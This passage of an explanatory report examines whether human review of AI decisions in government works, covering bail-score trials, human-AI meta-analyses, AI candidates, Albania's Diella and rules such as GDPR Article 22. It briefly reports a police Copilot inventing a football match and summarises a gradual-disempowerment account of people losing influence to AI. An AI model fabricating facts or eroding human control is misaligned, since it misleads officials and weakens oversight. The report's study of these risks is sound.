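Money may explain part of this result. Participants earned more if the applicant they picked performed well, and the generic system predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 92 percent compared with 85 percent). In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Caseworkers don't get such a bonus, but they are under similar pressure if their managers count the files they close.

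The Commission's accounts of the experiment differ in emphasis. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow either system. Both can be true if overseers gave the advice limited weight regardless of its quality.

An average catch rate can hide large differences in which errors a reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 30 percent of errors overall might catch half of those that harm applicants they sympathise with and very few of the rest. A system trained on past officials' decisions may also reproduce their prejudices, so its errors may be the ones that current officials are least likely to notice.

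### Judges who saw a risk score

Courts offer better evidence than mock tasks because the decisions are real. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and not in others. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, this was the first randomised field trial of how AI risk assessments affect judges' decisions. It ran for 30 months between 2017 and 2019 (*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, 2025). A court employee numbered cases in order of arrival, which made it effectively random which cases included the assessment (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). The judge also had other information and could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

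A judge's decision can differ from a recommendation by coincidence, so a high rate of disagreement does not necessarily show vigorous review. In interim figures that Ben-Michael and colleagues published, the judge rejected 162 of the 335 cash bail recommendations made when the score was shown, or 48 percent. In the cases where the judge did not see the score, the decision differed from 57 percent of the recommendations for cash bail. Overall, showing the score raised agreement with it from about 70 to 75.5 percent.

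That small shift did not make the judge's decisions detectably more or less accurate. There was also no sign that the judge was especially good at choosing which recommendations to reject.

In the trial, the judge's review still prevented many of the mistakes that would have come from following the harsher score alone. But the judge would have avoided them without the score too, so the county gained no accuracy from buying a tool and having a judge check it. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that the judge should see the score only in the minority of cases with fairly high risk scores and a warning about violence. Even that would cut the error rate by only about one percentage point.

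In a larger trial in Utah, judges departed from the same score in the opposite direction. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests in four counties. Judges decided from written files, without a hearing. They had the charges, the arresting officer's sworn statement, any criminal record they chose to look up and, in a random half of cases, the score and its recommendation. In 46.1 percent of the cases with the score, the recommendation was release without cash bail, but the judge required cash bail anyway. Judges therefore rejected almost three-quarters of the recommendations for release.

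| Trial | Recommendation | Judge saw it and decided otherwise | Judge did not see it and decided otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | Cash bail | 48% | 57% |
| Dane County | No cash bail | 11% | 15% |
| Utah | No cash bail | 72% | 80% |
| Utah | Anything stricter | 16% | 15% |

The Utah data don't show whether the judges there were making mistakes or catching the tool's, as the Wisconsin judge may have been. Police rearrested 11.8 percent of defendants within two years when the score recommended release and the judge agreed, 14.8 percent when the judge set cash bail against the score's recommendation, and 23.9 percent when the recommendation and the judge's decision were both strict. So the judges overrode the score for people who were only slightly more likely to be rearrested than those they released. But people can't be rearrested while in jail, so the cash bail group might have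 had a higher rearrest rate if the judges had released them.

Imai and colleagues also compared judges with and without the score under different assumptions about the harm done by a crime, by cash bail, and by imposing bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble. The more harm they attributed to bail itself, the stronger the case for showing judges the score. Under other assumptions the result was unclear. Whether the judges' overrides were mistakes therefore depends partly on how one weighs these harms.

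### What an override rate can show

An override rate measures only how often reviewers disagree with the AI. Yet agencies sometimes cite overrides as proof that staff are paying attention, and, according to Green, some official guidance treats a reviewer who rarely disagrees as a rubber stamp. In the housing example with a 5 percent error rate, the caseworker overrides 34 results in 1,000, and 19 of those overrides are wrong. The agency could report this 3.4 percent override rate as evidence of careful review, even though most of the overrides did harm.

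Evidence on real overrides is mostly discouraging. Green cites evidence from several parts of the United States that judges often override advice to release defendants, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in a study reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, used the random assignment of cases to compare judges' overrides with an algorithm's advice, and found that about 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

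The other 10 percent did better, so some reviewers can do the job. Green also mentions an evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the child welfare score, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. In Michigan, fraud findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often as fully automatic ones. Those cases may have differed in other ways, and their error rate was still very high. But it follows from the arithmetic that almost any check is likely to help with a system that bad.

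### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system each did alone and how well they did together. To compare very different tasks, the paper expressed differences in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

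People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.23. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is roughly how an agency works when it has a human reviewer.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Agencies that buy a system because it outperforms their staff are likely to be in the second situation.

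One set of experiments shows the difference clearly because it used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The AI was right 73 percent of the time, so it would make 270 errors in 1,000 cases.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Errors per 1,000, AI alone | Errors per 1,000, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 270 | 310 |
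| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 270 | 100 |

People were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, and they added more errors to the AI's answers than they removed. In the bird task, they removed well over half of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. If so, an agency can't use a clearer button or a longer warning to make up for a reviewer's lack of the knowledge needed to spot an error.

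The same group has repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the experiments, and by October 2026 had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. Almost all the studies were new, so the pattern does not seem to be specific to older technology.

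The shortfall is less certain than the gain, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. Humans also checked only a small sample of the agents' work, 30 papers at each stage. The estimated shortfall is slightly larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so this is not good evidence of a real increase.

The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, though they had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Online gig workers, who are common in such experiments, benefited less from AI than other participants, so experiments that rely on them may understate what professionals would gain. All these comparisons are exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways.

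A benefits office cannot predict its own results from either review, because results varied between experiments far more than chance would explain. The comparison with "the better of the two" is also demanding, because the better one is identified after the results are in, while an agency may not know beforehand whether its staff or its software is more accurate. If the law requires a person to decide, the comparison with people working alone matters more, and people usually do better with AI than without it.

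Most of the evidence from courts and police concerns scores and predictions, so it may not apply to chatbots. Rystrøm and colleagues found that 41 percent of the papers they sampled on AI in government drew broader conclusions than the system studied could support. A risk score is a single number that a judge can weigh against everything else in the file. A chatbot's draft refusal includes written reasons, which give the reviewer more to check but may also make the refusal look better supported than it is.

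### Conditions for useful review

The most basic thing a reviewer needs to catch the AI's mistakes is information that doesn't come from the AI. A reviewer who reads only the AI's summary of a file can't discover that the summary left out a payslip. The reviewer also needs to form an independent opinion. Green reports that people work better with algorithms if they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. The housing caseworker would read the application, write down "grant" or "refuse", and only then see the system's proposal.

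A thorough human review takes about as long as deciding the case without AI, which removes most of the time saved by using it. An agency could do such reviews for a random sample of files and for the decisions that would do the most harm if wrong, such as ending a tenant's benefit.

Any of these arrangements can fail when reviewers are short of time. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* that even when a system has an override function, staff may be unable to use it because the interface is poor or they are too rushed. The paper gives no data on how much time is enough, and the amount probably varies a great deal between a routine income check and a disputed household.

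Reviewers also need authority to reject the AI's result without having to argue for it. A reviewer without authority can't correct an error even after spotting it. But authority doesn't guarantee good overrides, since the Utah judges had complete authority and used it freely. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also asked for guidance on when to override the AI. A rule such as "check the tenancy agreement whenever the system counts a lodger" would help a caseworker more than an instruction to use professional judgement.

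Training is worthwhile for the same reason, especially if staff see real errors the system has made. But an agency shouldn't rely on training alone, because there is evidence that it doesn't eliminate automation bias.

The most promising change may be to have people review only the cases where errors are most common. Suppose the agency can identify 200 of the 1,000 applications, perhaps those with lodgers or irregular wages, that contain 40 of the system's 50 errors. The same caseworker reviews only these, corrects 12 errors and wrongly reverses about 3 of the 160 correct results. The total falls from 50 to 41, whereas reviewing all 1,000 raised it to 54.

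Selective review works only if the agency knows where its system tends to fail. Ten errors remain among the 800 applications that nobody reviews, and they may be the strangest ones. The agency would need random checks and a working appeals process to find them. Selective review also makes those 800 decisions fully automatic, which some laws restrict.

### Proving that oversight works

As an alternative to oversight policies, Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using any algorithm for a decision before it adopted one. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate the technology became.

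For the remaining decisions, the agency would consider how much discretion each one needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous, public tests, Green thinks that the algorithm should mostly decide and that too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm only where tests show that it improves their decisions.

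The agency would also have to test how well people oversee the system. Green suggests starting with quick, cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, then repeating them with the staff who will use the system. The agency would publish the results and need approval from the public or an elected body before using the system. City departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already need the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Once the system is running, the agency would keep tracking when staff override it, for example to see whether overrides fall more heavily on one racial group.

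A benefits office could use a test of this kind to measure c and f in the formula directly. It could take 500 old applications whose correct outcome is known, add the system's results, including some wrong ones, and give them to caseworkers under their normal workload. The share of wrong results they corrected would be c, and the share of correct results they reversed would be f. To keep measuring after the launch, the office would need to record both the system's recommendation and the final decision. Abbasi and colleagues propose that the supplier's contract require these records, along with trials by representative users before the agency accepts the product.

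Green's proposal has drawbacks. People may concentrate harder than usual when they know they are being tested, and a small council may not be able to afford a test. Suppliers also update their models often, so a result may not hold a few months later. And the proposal requires proof only from the new system, although the New York bail study suggests that unaided judges can also do a lot of avoidable harm.

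These are reasons to keep the tests small, repeat them, and have staff without the AI review the same files. An agency that decides tens of thousands of claims a year has enough staff time to check 500. Without such a test, the agency has no good grounds for telling the public that its reviewers catch the system's mistakes.

None of the procedure would apply when an official relies on a chatbot informally, because no agency has tested or approved the chatbot for that use. Only the official who asked for the answer checks it, and nobody knows how often that official would notice a mistake.

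## If officials only pass on the AI's answer, why keep them?

In October 2026, after South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, posted Gemini's answer to his critics, Lee Jun-seok, a lawmaker and former leader of the small opposition Reform Party, wrote on Facebook that if the president meant to run the country on a chatbot's answers, the chatbot might as well have his job. Lee Jun-seok meant this as a criticism, Yi reports, but the same reasoning can serve as a proposal. It is a fair argument for dropping a caseworker's signature that changes nothing, but a poor one for replacing a president or a lawmaker, who chooses what to ask and can lose office over the result. Attempts to put an AI system in political office have so far attracted a lot of publicity but transferred little real power.

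### From criticism to proposal

Lee Jun-seok argues that if governing were just a matter of asking Gemini, Gemini could do it alone. This is an argument against governing that way only if a chatbot president is a ridiculous idea. Someone who doesn't find it ridiculous could conclude instead that, since the president does govern by asking Gemini, Gemini might as well have the job. The Rasmussen Reports poll of young American voters suggests that some people would agree.

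Applied to any official, the proposal runs:

1. The official adds nothing to the AI's answer.
2. An official who adds nothing costs time and money.
3. So the government should remove the official and use the AI's answer directly.

### Does the official really add nothing?

The premise that officials only pass on the AI's answer is false of President Lee, who had called for investigators to attend Cabinet meetings months before he posted Gemini's answer. It is closer to true of Justin Fox, the official who used ChatGPT to pick humanities grants to cancel and could not name one he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. But Fox wrote the question he gave ChatGPT, and a different question would have produced a different list of grants.

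An AI system that decides alone still works from instructions that a person wrote, so removing the official who passes on its answers moves some of the choices to that person, who may be a programmer at the supplier. This could be an improvement if that person is more competent than the official and more open about the choices.

Caseworkers who approve a queue of finished decisions are more likely to only pass on the AI's answer, because they don't write the question. An agency can test whether they do by mixing old files with known errors into the queue. If a caseworker corrects none of the errors and changes none of the correct results, they are only passing on the AI's answers. A low override rate isn't enough to prove this, because a few corrections may be worth the whole cost of checking. Suppose 1,000 checks take six minutes each and the caseworker's time costs €40 an hour. The checks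 cost €4,000. If they correct five errors and add none, each correction costs €800, which is worth paying to stop a tenant from losing a flat but not to prevent a €50 overpayment.

An official who has always agreed with the system can also still reject an answer. Companies change their models without warning, and someone who has approved a thousand sensible answers might stop the first absurd one. Past approvals can't show how useful this safeguard is, but people find it hard to stay alert after so many good answers.

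### What else is the official for?

Officials cost money, and a tenant waits longer for a decision if a caseworker has to approve it. But there is at least one reason to keep officials even if they don't improve the AI's answer. People can question them and remove those who govern badly. A parliament can summon a minister, and voters can dismiss a president, whereas a program loses nothing if it is replaced.

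This reply does not justify keeping every official. A caseworker who approved a refusal without reading it cannot explain it, and keeping the post so that somebody can take the blame would create the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. Accountability also does not require an official in every case. Norway's welfare agency remains answerable for the claims its software decides alone, because applicants can appeal.

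The argument for removing officials who only pass on the AI's answer is weaker for more senior officials. If a country removes a caseworker, an agency head, a minister and a legislature can still change the system and answer for it. If it also removed its president and legislators, the most powerful people left would be those who control the AI system, and nobody would have elected them.

### Making the official do the work

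The two premises support a different conclusion just as well. If a warehouse guard sleeps through every shift, the owner can dismiss the guard or insist that the guard stay awake. Which is better depends on what the warehouse contains and how well the guard does the job when awake.

For benefit claims, the case for keeping caseworkers depends on whether they have anything to contribute. If the system already makes fewer errors than the staff, telling staff to try harder may produce more errors. If a caseworker can phone the landlord and find out whether a lodger really lives there, the agency should insist on the call.

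Much of what elected officials do, by contrast, can't be judged by counting errors. A council member deciding whether residents pay a water fee once or every year can hear from those residents, take a position and defend it. If a member does none of this, voters can elect somebody who will, an option the middleman argument leaves out.

### How the first premise comes true

An official who contributes a lot today may contribute nothing in ten years, even if nobody intends it. Performance figures alone can cause this. When caseworkers review an accurate system's decisions, they can introduce more errors than they correct, and a manager who notices this will sensibly tell them to override less. They will then spoil fewer correct results but also catch fewer mistakes, and whoever reviews the budget next will find that they hardly ever change anything. The figures may also be misleading, because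 an agency that learns of errors only through appeals will count a wrongful refusal as correct whenever the tenant doesn't contest it.

Pressure to cut costs has a similar effect. An agency that gets 100,000 claims a year and spends six minutes checking each needs 10,000 hours of work, or about six full-time caseworkers. At one minute per claim, it needs only one caseworker. That person has no time to open a payslip and so adds nothing, which seems to justify cutting their job too.

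Sometimes officials have little choice but to rely on AI because there is too much work. The lawyers who draft bills for the US House are already struggling with AI-written text. If companies, lobbyists and claimants all use AI to write longer and more frequent submissions, an office will fall behind unless it also uses AI to read them, and its staff will then be able to check only a sample.

People also lose skills they stop using. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so a heavier workload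 or some other change may explain part of the drop, and spotting growths on a screen is not much like judging a hardship claim. In public agencies, caseworkers with 20 years' experience may remember how to decide a case about a disputed household, but new staff who only ever approve finished decisions never learn how, and they will eventually be the senior staff who hear appeals.

Officials can avoid blame by agreeing with the system, even when they think it is probably wrong. Suppose a caseworker thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the system has wrongly refused a tenant. Overriding the refusal then has a 40 percent chance of being a mistake. If managers punish a wrong override more than 1.5 times as severely as a wrong approval, a caseworker who wants to avoid blame will approve the refusal anyway. Managers may well punish wrong overrides that much more severely, because an override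 is visibly one person's choice when everybody else approves.

Governments also compete. If one country's AI system grants building permits in an hour, investors will ask why its neighbour takes six months. The pressure to keep up is much greater in a military crisis, because a government may fear that its rival won't wait for human review. Each government might prefer that all of them kept people involved, but none wants to be the only one that does.

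### A state that no longer needs its people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), follows these pressures much further, starting from the idea that elections are only part of the reason governments serve their people. Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police, so they have to keep the population reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. If AI does most of the work and produces most of the wealth, governments will depend less on their people. People may keep the right to vote, but they will have lost most of their other ways of putting pressure on the state.

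This can happen through replacements that each look sensible at the time, even if nobody seizes power and no AI system turns against its owners. Changes in one area can also speed up changes in another, for example if companies that have grown rich from AI use the money to influence lawmakers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of human influence could eventually become irreversible.

On this account, the middleman argument is incomplete because clerks and soldiers also limit a government's power, which it cannot exercise without them. A clerk who adds nothing to a thousand routine decisions can still refuse to carry out an illegal one, or tell a reporter about it. This check is not fully reliable, since Robodebt ran for years despite the early legal advice.

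Norway is one well-known exception to the idea that governments serve people because they need them. Its government gets a large part of its income from oil and gas, yet it is still one of the world's most stable democracies. Defenders of the theory can answer that Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and that people still run its courts, ministries and army. Both points are true, but the democracies now adopting AI were also democracies before they adopted it.

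Citizens could also use AI. A capable assistant could make it far easier to follow a budget debate or challenge a refusal, which would give people back some of the influence they lose as workers. How much they regain depends on whether everyone can get a good assistant and whether it serves its user rather than the company that sells it.

The early steps in the account have fair support, because officials already follow chatbots' advice and some agencies have automated whole categories of decisions. The last steps are a forecast. No country has yet stopped needing its people's labour, and nobody knows whether voters would react before that happened. The claim that the loss would be permanent is the hardest to support, because it is true only if every later attempt to reverse the loss fails.

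### What pushes the other way

Voters are the most obvious obstacle to handing power to AI, since most people in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey would never let it make the rules. Courts have also pushed back, most clearly when a US federal judge refused to let the government shift responsibility for the cancelled humanities grants to ChatGPT. Embarrassing errors can also quickly halt the use of a tool, as when West Midlands Police suspended Copilot after it came out that it had made up a football match.

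Few politicians will vote to abolish their own jobs, but they have less reason to resist handing the work to AI. A lawmaker can keep the seat and let a chatbot write the bills without telling anyone. Voters and courts cannot object to this if they don't know about it.

These forces are therefore much better at preventing AI from formally replacing officials than at preventing officials from informally relying on it. A government will face lawsuits and protests if it announces an AI president, but may face none if its president privately follows a chatbot's advice. The offices will probably survive while the people in them decide less and less.

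### AI candidates

Several campaigns have openly run on the middleman argument. In 2024 Victor Miller, a resident of Cheyenne, Wyoming, ran for mayor with a chatbot called VIC ("Virtual Integrated Citizen"). Frustrated with officials who did not comply with public records requests, he gave ChatGPT several thousand legal and municipal documents. He called himself its "meat avatar" and said that VIC would make the mayor's decisions without his intervention. OpenAI cut off his access during the campaign for breaking its rules.

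In *AI Serving Elected Office*, the election technologist Gregory Miller pointed out that Wyoming law requires a qualified voter to be a US citizen, a resident of the state and at least 18. VIC could hardly meet those conditions, so the mayor would in practice have been Victor Miller (no relation). Gregory Miller also asked what would happen if Victor Miller died in office, and objected that one person would decide which information the chatbot saw on each issue. That objection undermines the campaign's premise, because a man who picks the documents, types the question and signs the result does much more than pass on an answer. Victor Miller could also have stopped consulting VIC at any time after taking office.

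Kayser-Bril reports in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that VIC got 327 of about 11,500 votes, just under 3 percent. Andrew Gray, a lawyer, did worse when he stood in northern England a year earlier, getting 99 of about 36,000 votes. He had promised to follow the results of Polis, a program that gathers people's opinions.

AI Steve, a chatbot version of the businessman Steve Endacott, stood in Brighton Pavilion at the British general election of July 2024. Endacott was the legal candidate and received 179 votes. He planned to collect residents' views through the chatbot and to vote in Parliament as a panel of local volunteers told him. Under this plan, the chatbot would mostly have carried messages between voters and their representative.

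These results are weak evidence of how people would vote on a highly capable AI system. All three men were little-known outsiders, who tend to do badly anyway, and the technology was much weaker than it is now. But all three campaigns needed a human who could legally hold the office, and voters had only his promise that he would do as he was told.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania went further than any of these candidates, at least in name. Its National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) launched Diella in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. Diella used OpenAI models supplied by Microsoft to guide people to the service they needed. A later version added a voice and an avatar of a woman in traditional dress. By mid-2025 people had used it to get more than 36,000 documents, though the portal's existing software produced them.

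In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as a minister in his new Cabinet and promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". The legal documents were more modest. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Diella was missing from the list of 16 Cabinet members that President Bajram Begaj approved, and that under the constitution every member must be a natural person. Begaj's decree of 12 September instead made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". The president's office explained that this article gave a specific function to the prime minister, according to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*

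Six days later, Rama gave part of his speaking time in parliament to a video of the avatar, saying the decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes without the usual debate on the government's programme. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the opposition had "found itself debating an avatar" when it should have been debating the government's legitimacy.

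Rama later played down the idea that Diella governs. "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" he said, according to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*. He called it a tool for processing data quickly and said humans remained entirely responsible for decisions.

### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that concerned the virtual minister. They argued that Begaj had created a new kind of ministry and given Rama a responsibility that had no basis in the constitution or law. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request by a majority.

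In its first ruling on AI, Albania's Constitutional Court held that using AI cannot change who exercises public powers or who answers for them. It also held that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace those powers, according to its statement in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026).

The court then examined three possible grounds for reviewing the decrees and found that none applied. It can review general rules, but the disputed wording affected only Rama and created no new powers or structures. It can settle disputes over powers between branches of government, but the 39 members were not a party to one and the decrees did not directly affect them. It can also check whether somebody was eligible for a constitutional office, but it found no officeholder whose eligibility it could check.

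The full reasons followed on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described Diella as a computer program for processing data in public procurement. It found that the rules on who may be a minister do not apply to Diella because it has no legal capacity or rights, and that Diella is not a ministry because it has no organisation, property or legal responsibility for its actions. According to the headline of 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the court also held that creating the platform was within the prime minister's powers and that Diella exercises no public functions. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

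The government won its case because Diella is not legally a minister. Under the ruling, the legal power stays with Rama and the officials who run tenders, but the ruling does not settle how much of the work those officials have to do themselves. If a tender committee one day approves whichever bid Diella ranks first, it will still hold the legal power, and the middleman argument will fully apply to it.

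### Has any power moved?

There is no public evidence that Diella has chosen a winning bid. In October 2025, DW found no sign that Diella had a real decision-making role, and one technology expert called it "just a chatbot". In August 2026, the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

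The day after the court published its reasons, Rama said in Paris that Albania was aiming to run public procurement entirely with AI, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* (2026). A week later, the government used its Diella avatar to present a new centralised procurement system in a video message. The video gave Diella no power over contracts, but procurement run entirely by AI would transfer real power, even if no AI system held the title of minister.

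Such a transfer might not reduce corruption. Kayser-Bril argues that a system nobody can audit would suit corrupt officials, because they could favour a bidder by changing the code or the training data without leaving a trace. The government says that Diella's decisions will be auditable, which would answer much of this objection if independent auditors get full access. In December 2025, however, prosecutors took measures against eight people, including the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders in return for kickbacks. As of August 2026, the investigation was continuing and nobody had been indicted. The tenders in question did not include Diella's development.

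Two less famous Albanian projects may matter sooner. Rama says that the Startup Albania platform will use AI to process new companies' grant applications, replacing a bureaucracy that too often rejects them automatically. If the system's assessment determines who gets the money, the government has delegated the decision, whatever the system's title. The government also plans 83 AI assistants for members of parliament, which should be working by the end of 2026, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*. They are meant to transcribe sessions, brief members on what they missed, and suggest how to respond in debates. A member who reads out those suggestions would be doing what Lee Jun-seok accused his president of doing.

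An official title can mean little. In 2023 Romania's government introduced Ion, an "AI councillor" that was supposed to summarise what citizens wanted. The prime minister's live conversation with it turned out to be staged, and its website stopped responding in early 2025.

Whether an AI's decisions would take effect without an official's agreement is a better guide to its power than its title. Victor Miller could have ignored VIC, and Rama can overrule or rewrite Diella. In Norway, a refusal from the benefits software takes effect before any caseworker has seen the claim. That software has more power over individual people than Diella is known to have had.

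## Which rules keep an official responsible, and do they work?

Most of the rules require a person to make the decision or to oversee the AI system that makes it. They work best when an agency openly adopts a system. They rarely stop an official from privately following a chatbot, because nobody else knows to check. Rights of appeal and duties to give reasons cover this case too, because they apply however the official reached the decision. Saved chat logs can show what the official asked and what the chatbot answered, but no rule can show how much thought the official gave to the answer.

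### A person must make the decision

The best-known of these rules is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU held that such a decision is unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it and protects the people affected.

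Governments mostly rely on the last exception. Under Article 22, a parliament can therefore let software decide housing benefit claims, but only by passing a law that says so. According to the court, that law must at least let people give their side, challenge the result and ask for a human to intervene.

The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after a negative report from the German credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms, but said the details were a trade secret and that its customers made the actual decisions. Lenders generally could not have explained the score either, because they don't know how SCHUFA calculates it. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation of the score. The court held that the score is itself a decision if it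 plays "a determining role", relying on a finding that banks refuse applicants with poor scores "in almost all cases".

The same reasoning could apply to an agency whose caseworkers nearly always follow a risk score. But if the test depends on how often they follow the score, an agency could try to escape Article 22 by telling its staff to reverse a few results each month, and those reversals might be wrong.

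Article 22 may well cover informal reliance too. If a caseworker pastes a tenant's file into a chatbot and copies the answer without thinking about it, no law authorises that decision. The court described the article as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it. But neither the tenant nor a regulator can act on a chat they don't know about. The article also doesn't cover lawmaking, because a city-wide water fee is not a decision about a particular person.

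The European Commission proposed rewriting the article in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' draft in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) kept the prohibition. A later draft from the Council of the EU (2026) would let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. That change matters little to a benefits office that relies on a statute. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament still had to settle its own. The existing article applies for now.

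Britain has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations fully automate most decisions if they tell the people affected and let them respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. These rules took effect in February 2026. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act also treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a caseworker's unthinking click should not count as involvement. It doesn't say how much involvement is meaningful, though ministers can make regulations about that. Britain now depends more on people challenging bad decisions afterwards, which doesn't help people who never challenge them.

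A California bill would bar state agencies from rejecting applications for benefits or licences solely because of an automated system, and a state Senate committee approved it in April 2026, ArcaMax reported. Treating refusals differently from approvals makes sense because staff time then goes to the decisions that could leave an eligible person without money for food or rent. But an agency could still comply by having one person click through hundreds of refusals a day.

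### When a letter is not a decision

An Australian case shows what can happen when the law requires human thought. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to waive all the interest. An officer, Celantano, typed information into a template, which produced a letter stating that the office would accept A$839,115.43, including interest, if he paid by the end of January. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich paid on time, but in 2016 the office refused to waive more than a very small part of the interest.

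Pintarich argued that the office had already decided to waive the interest and could not decide again. The Federal Court of Australia rejected this by two judges to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority reasoned that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion and then express it, and Celantano had never concluded that the office should waive the interest. Pintarich could not rely on a machine-generated letter with no mental decision behind it, as the Australian Lawyers Alliance (2019) explained. The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, wrote that people can make decisions without consciously thinking about them, or decide something other than they intended. He also noted that Pintarich had no reason to suspect the letter was a mistake. Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

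The ruling allowed an agency to disown a letter because its officer had not thought about it. The same reasoning might sometimes help citizens. If software refuses a tenant's claim and nobody reads the refusal, the tenant could argue that the agency has not yet decided the claim.

Some Australian statutes avoid this uncertainty by treating a computer's decision as the responsible official's. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), a guide for departments preparing bills, requires "express legislative authority" for any system that makes a decision under a statute. Senate committees then check whether the decisions involve discretion and whether the system would apply fixed criteria to cases that deserve individual attention, according to other guidance from the same office (2026). The choice to delegate must therefore be made publicly before formal delegation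 begins.

Informal reliance on AI easily passes the *Pintarich* test. An official who reads a chatbot's answer, accepts it and sends the letter has reached a conclusion and expressed it, even if this took ten seconds.

### A person must oversee the system

Other rules allow an AI system to play a large part in a decision but require people to supervise it.

| Rule | Which systems it covers | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
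|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | "High-risk" systems, including those that assess who qualifies for public benefits | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Testing, trained operators, human oversight and a route to appeal | Issued in April 2025, with a year for agencies to comply |
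| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal systems that make or support administrative decisions | An impact assessment, and a human final decision at the two highest of four impact levels | Binding on federal departments since 2020 |

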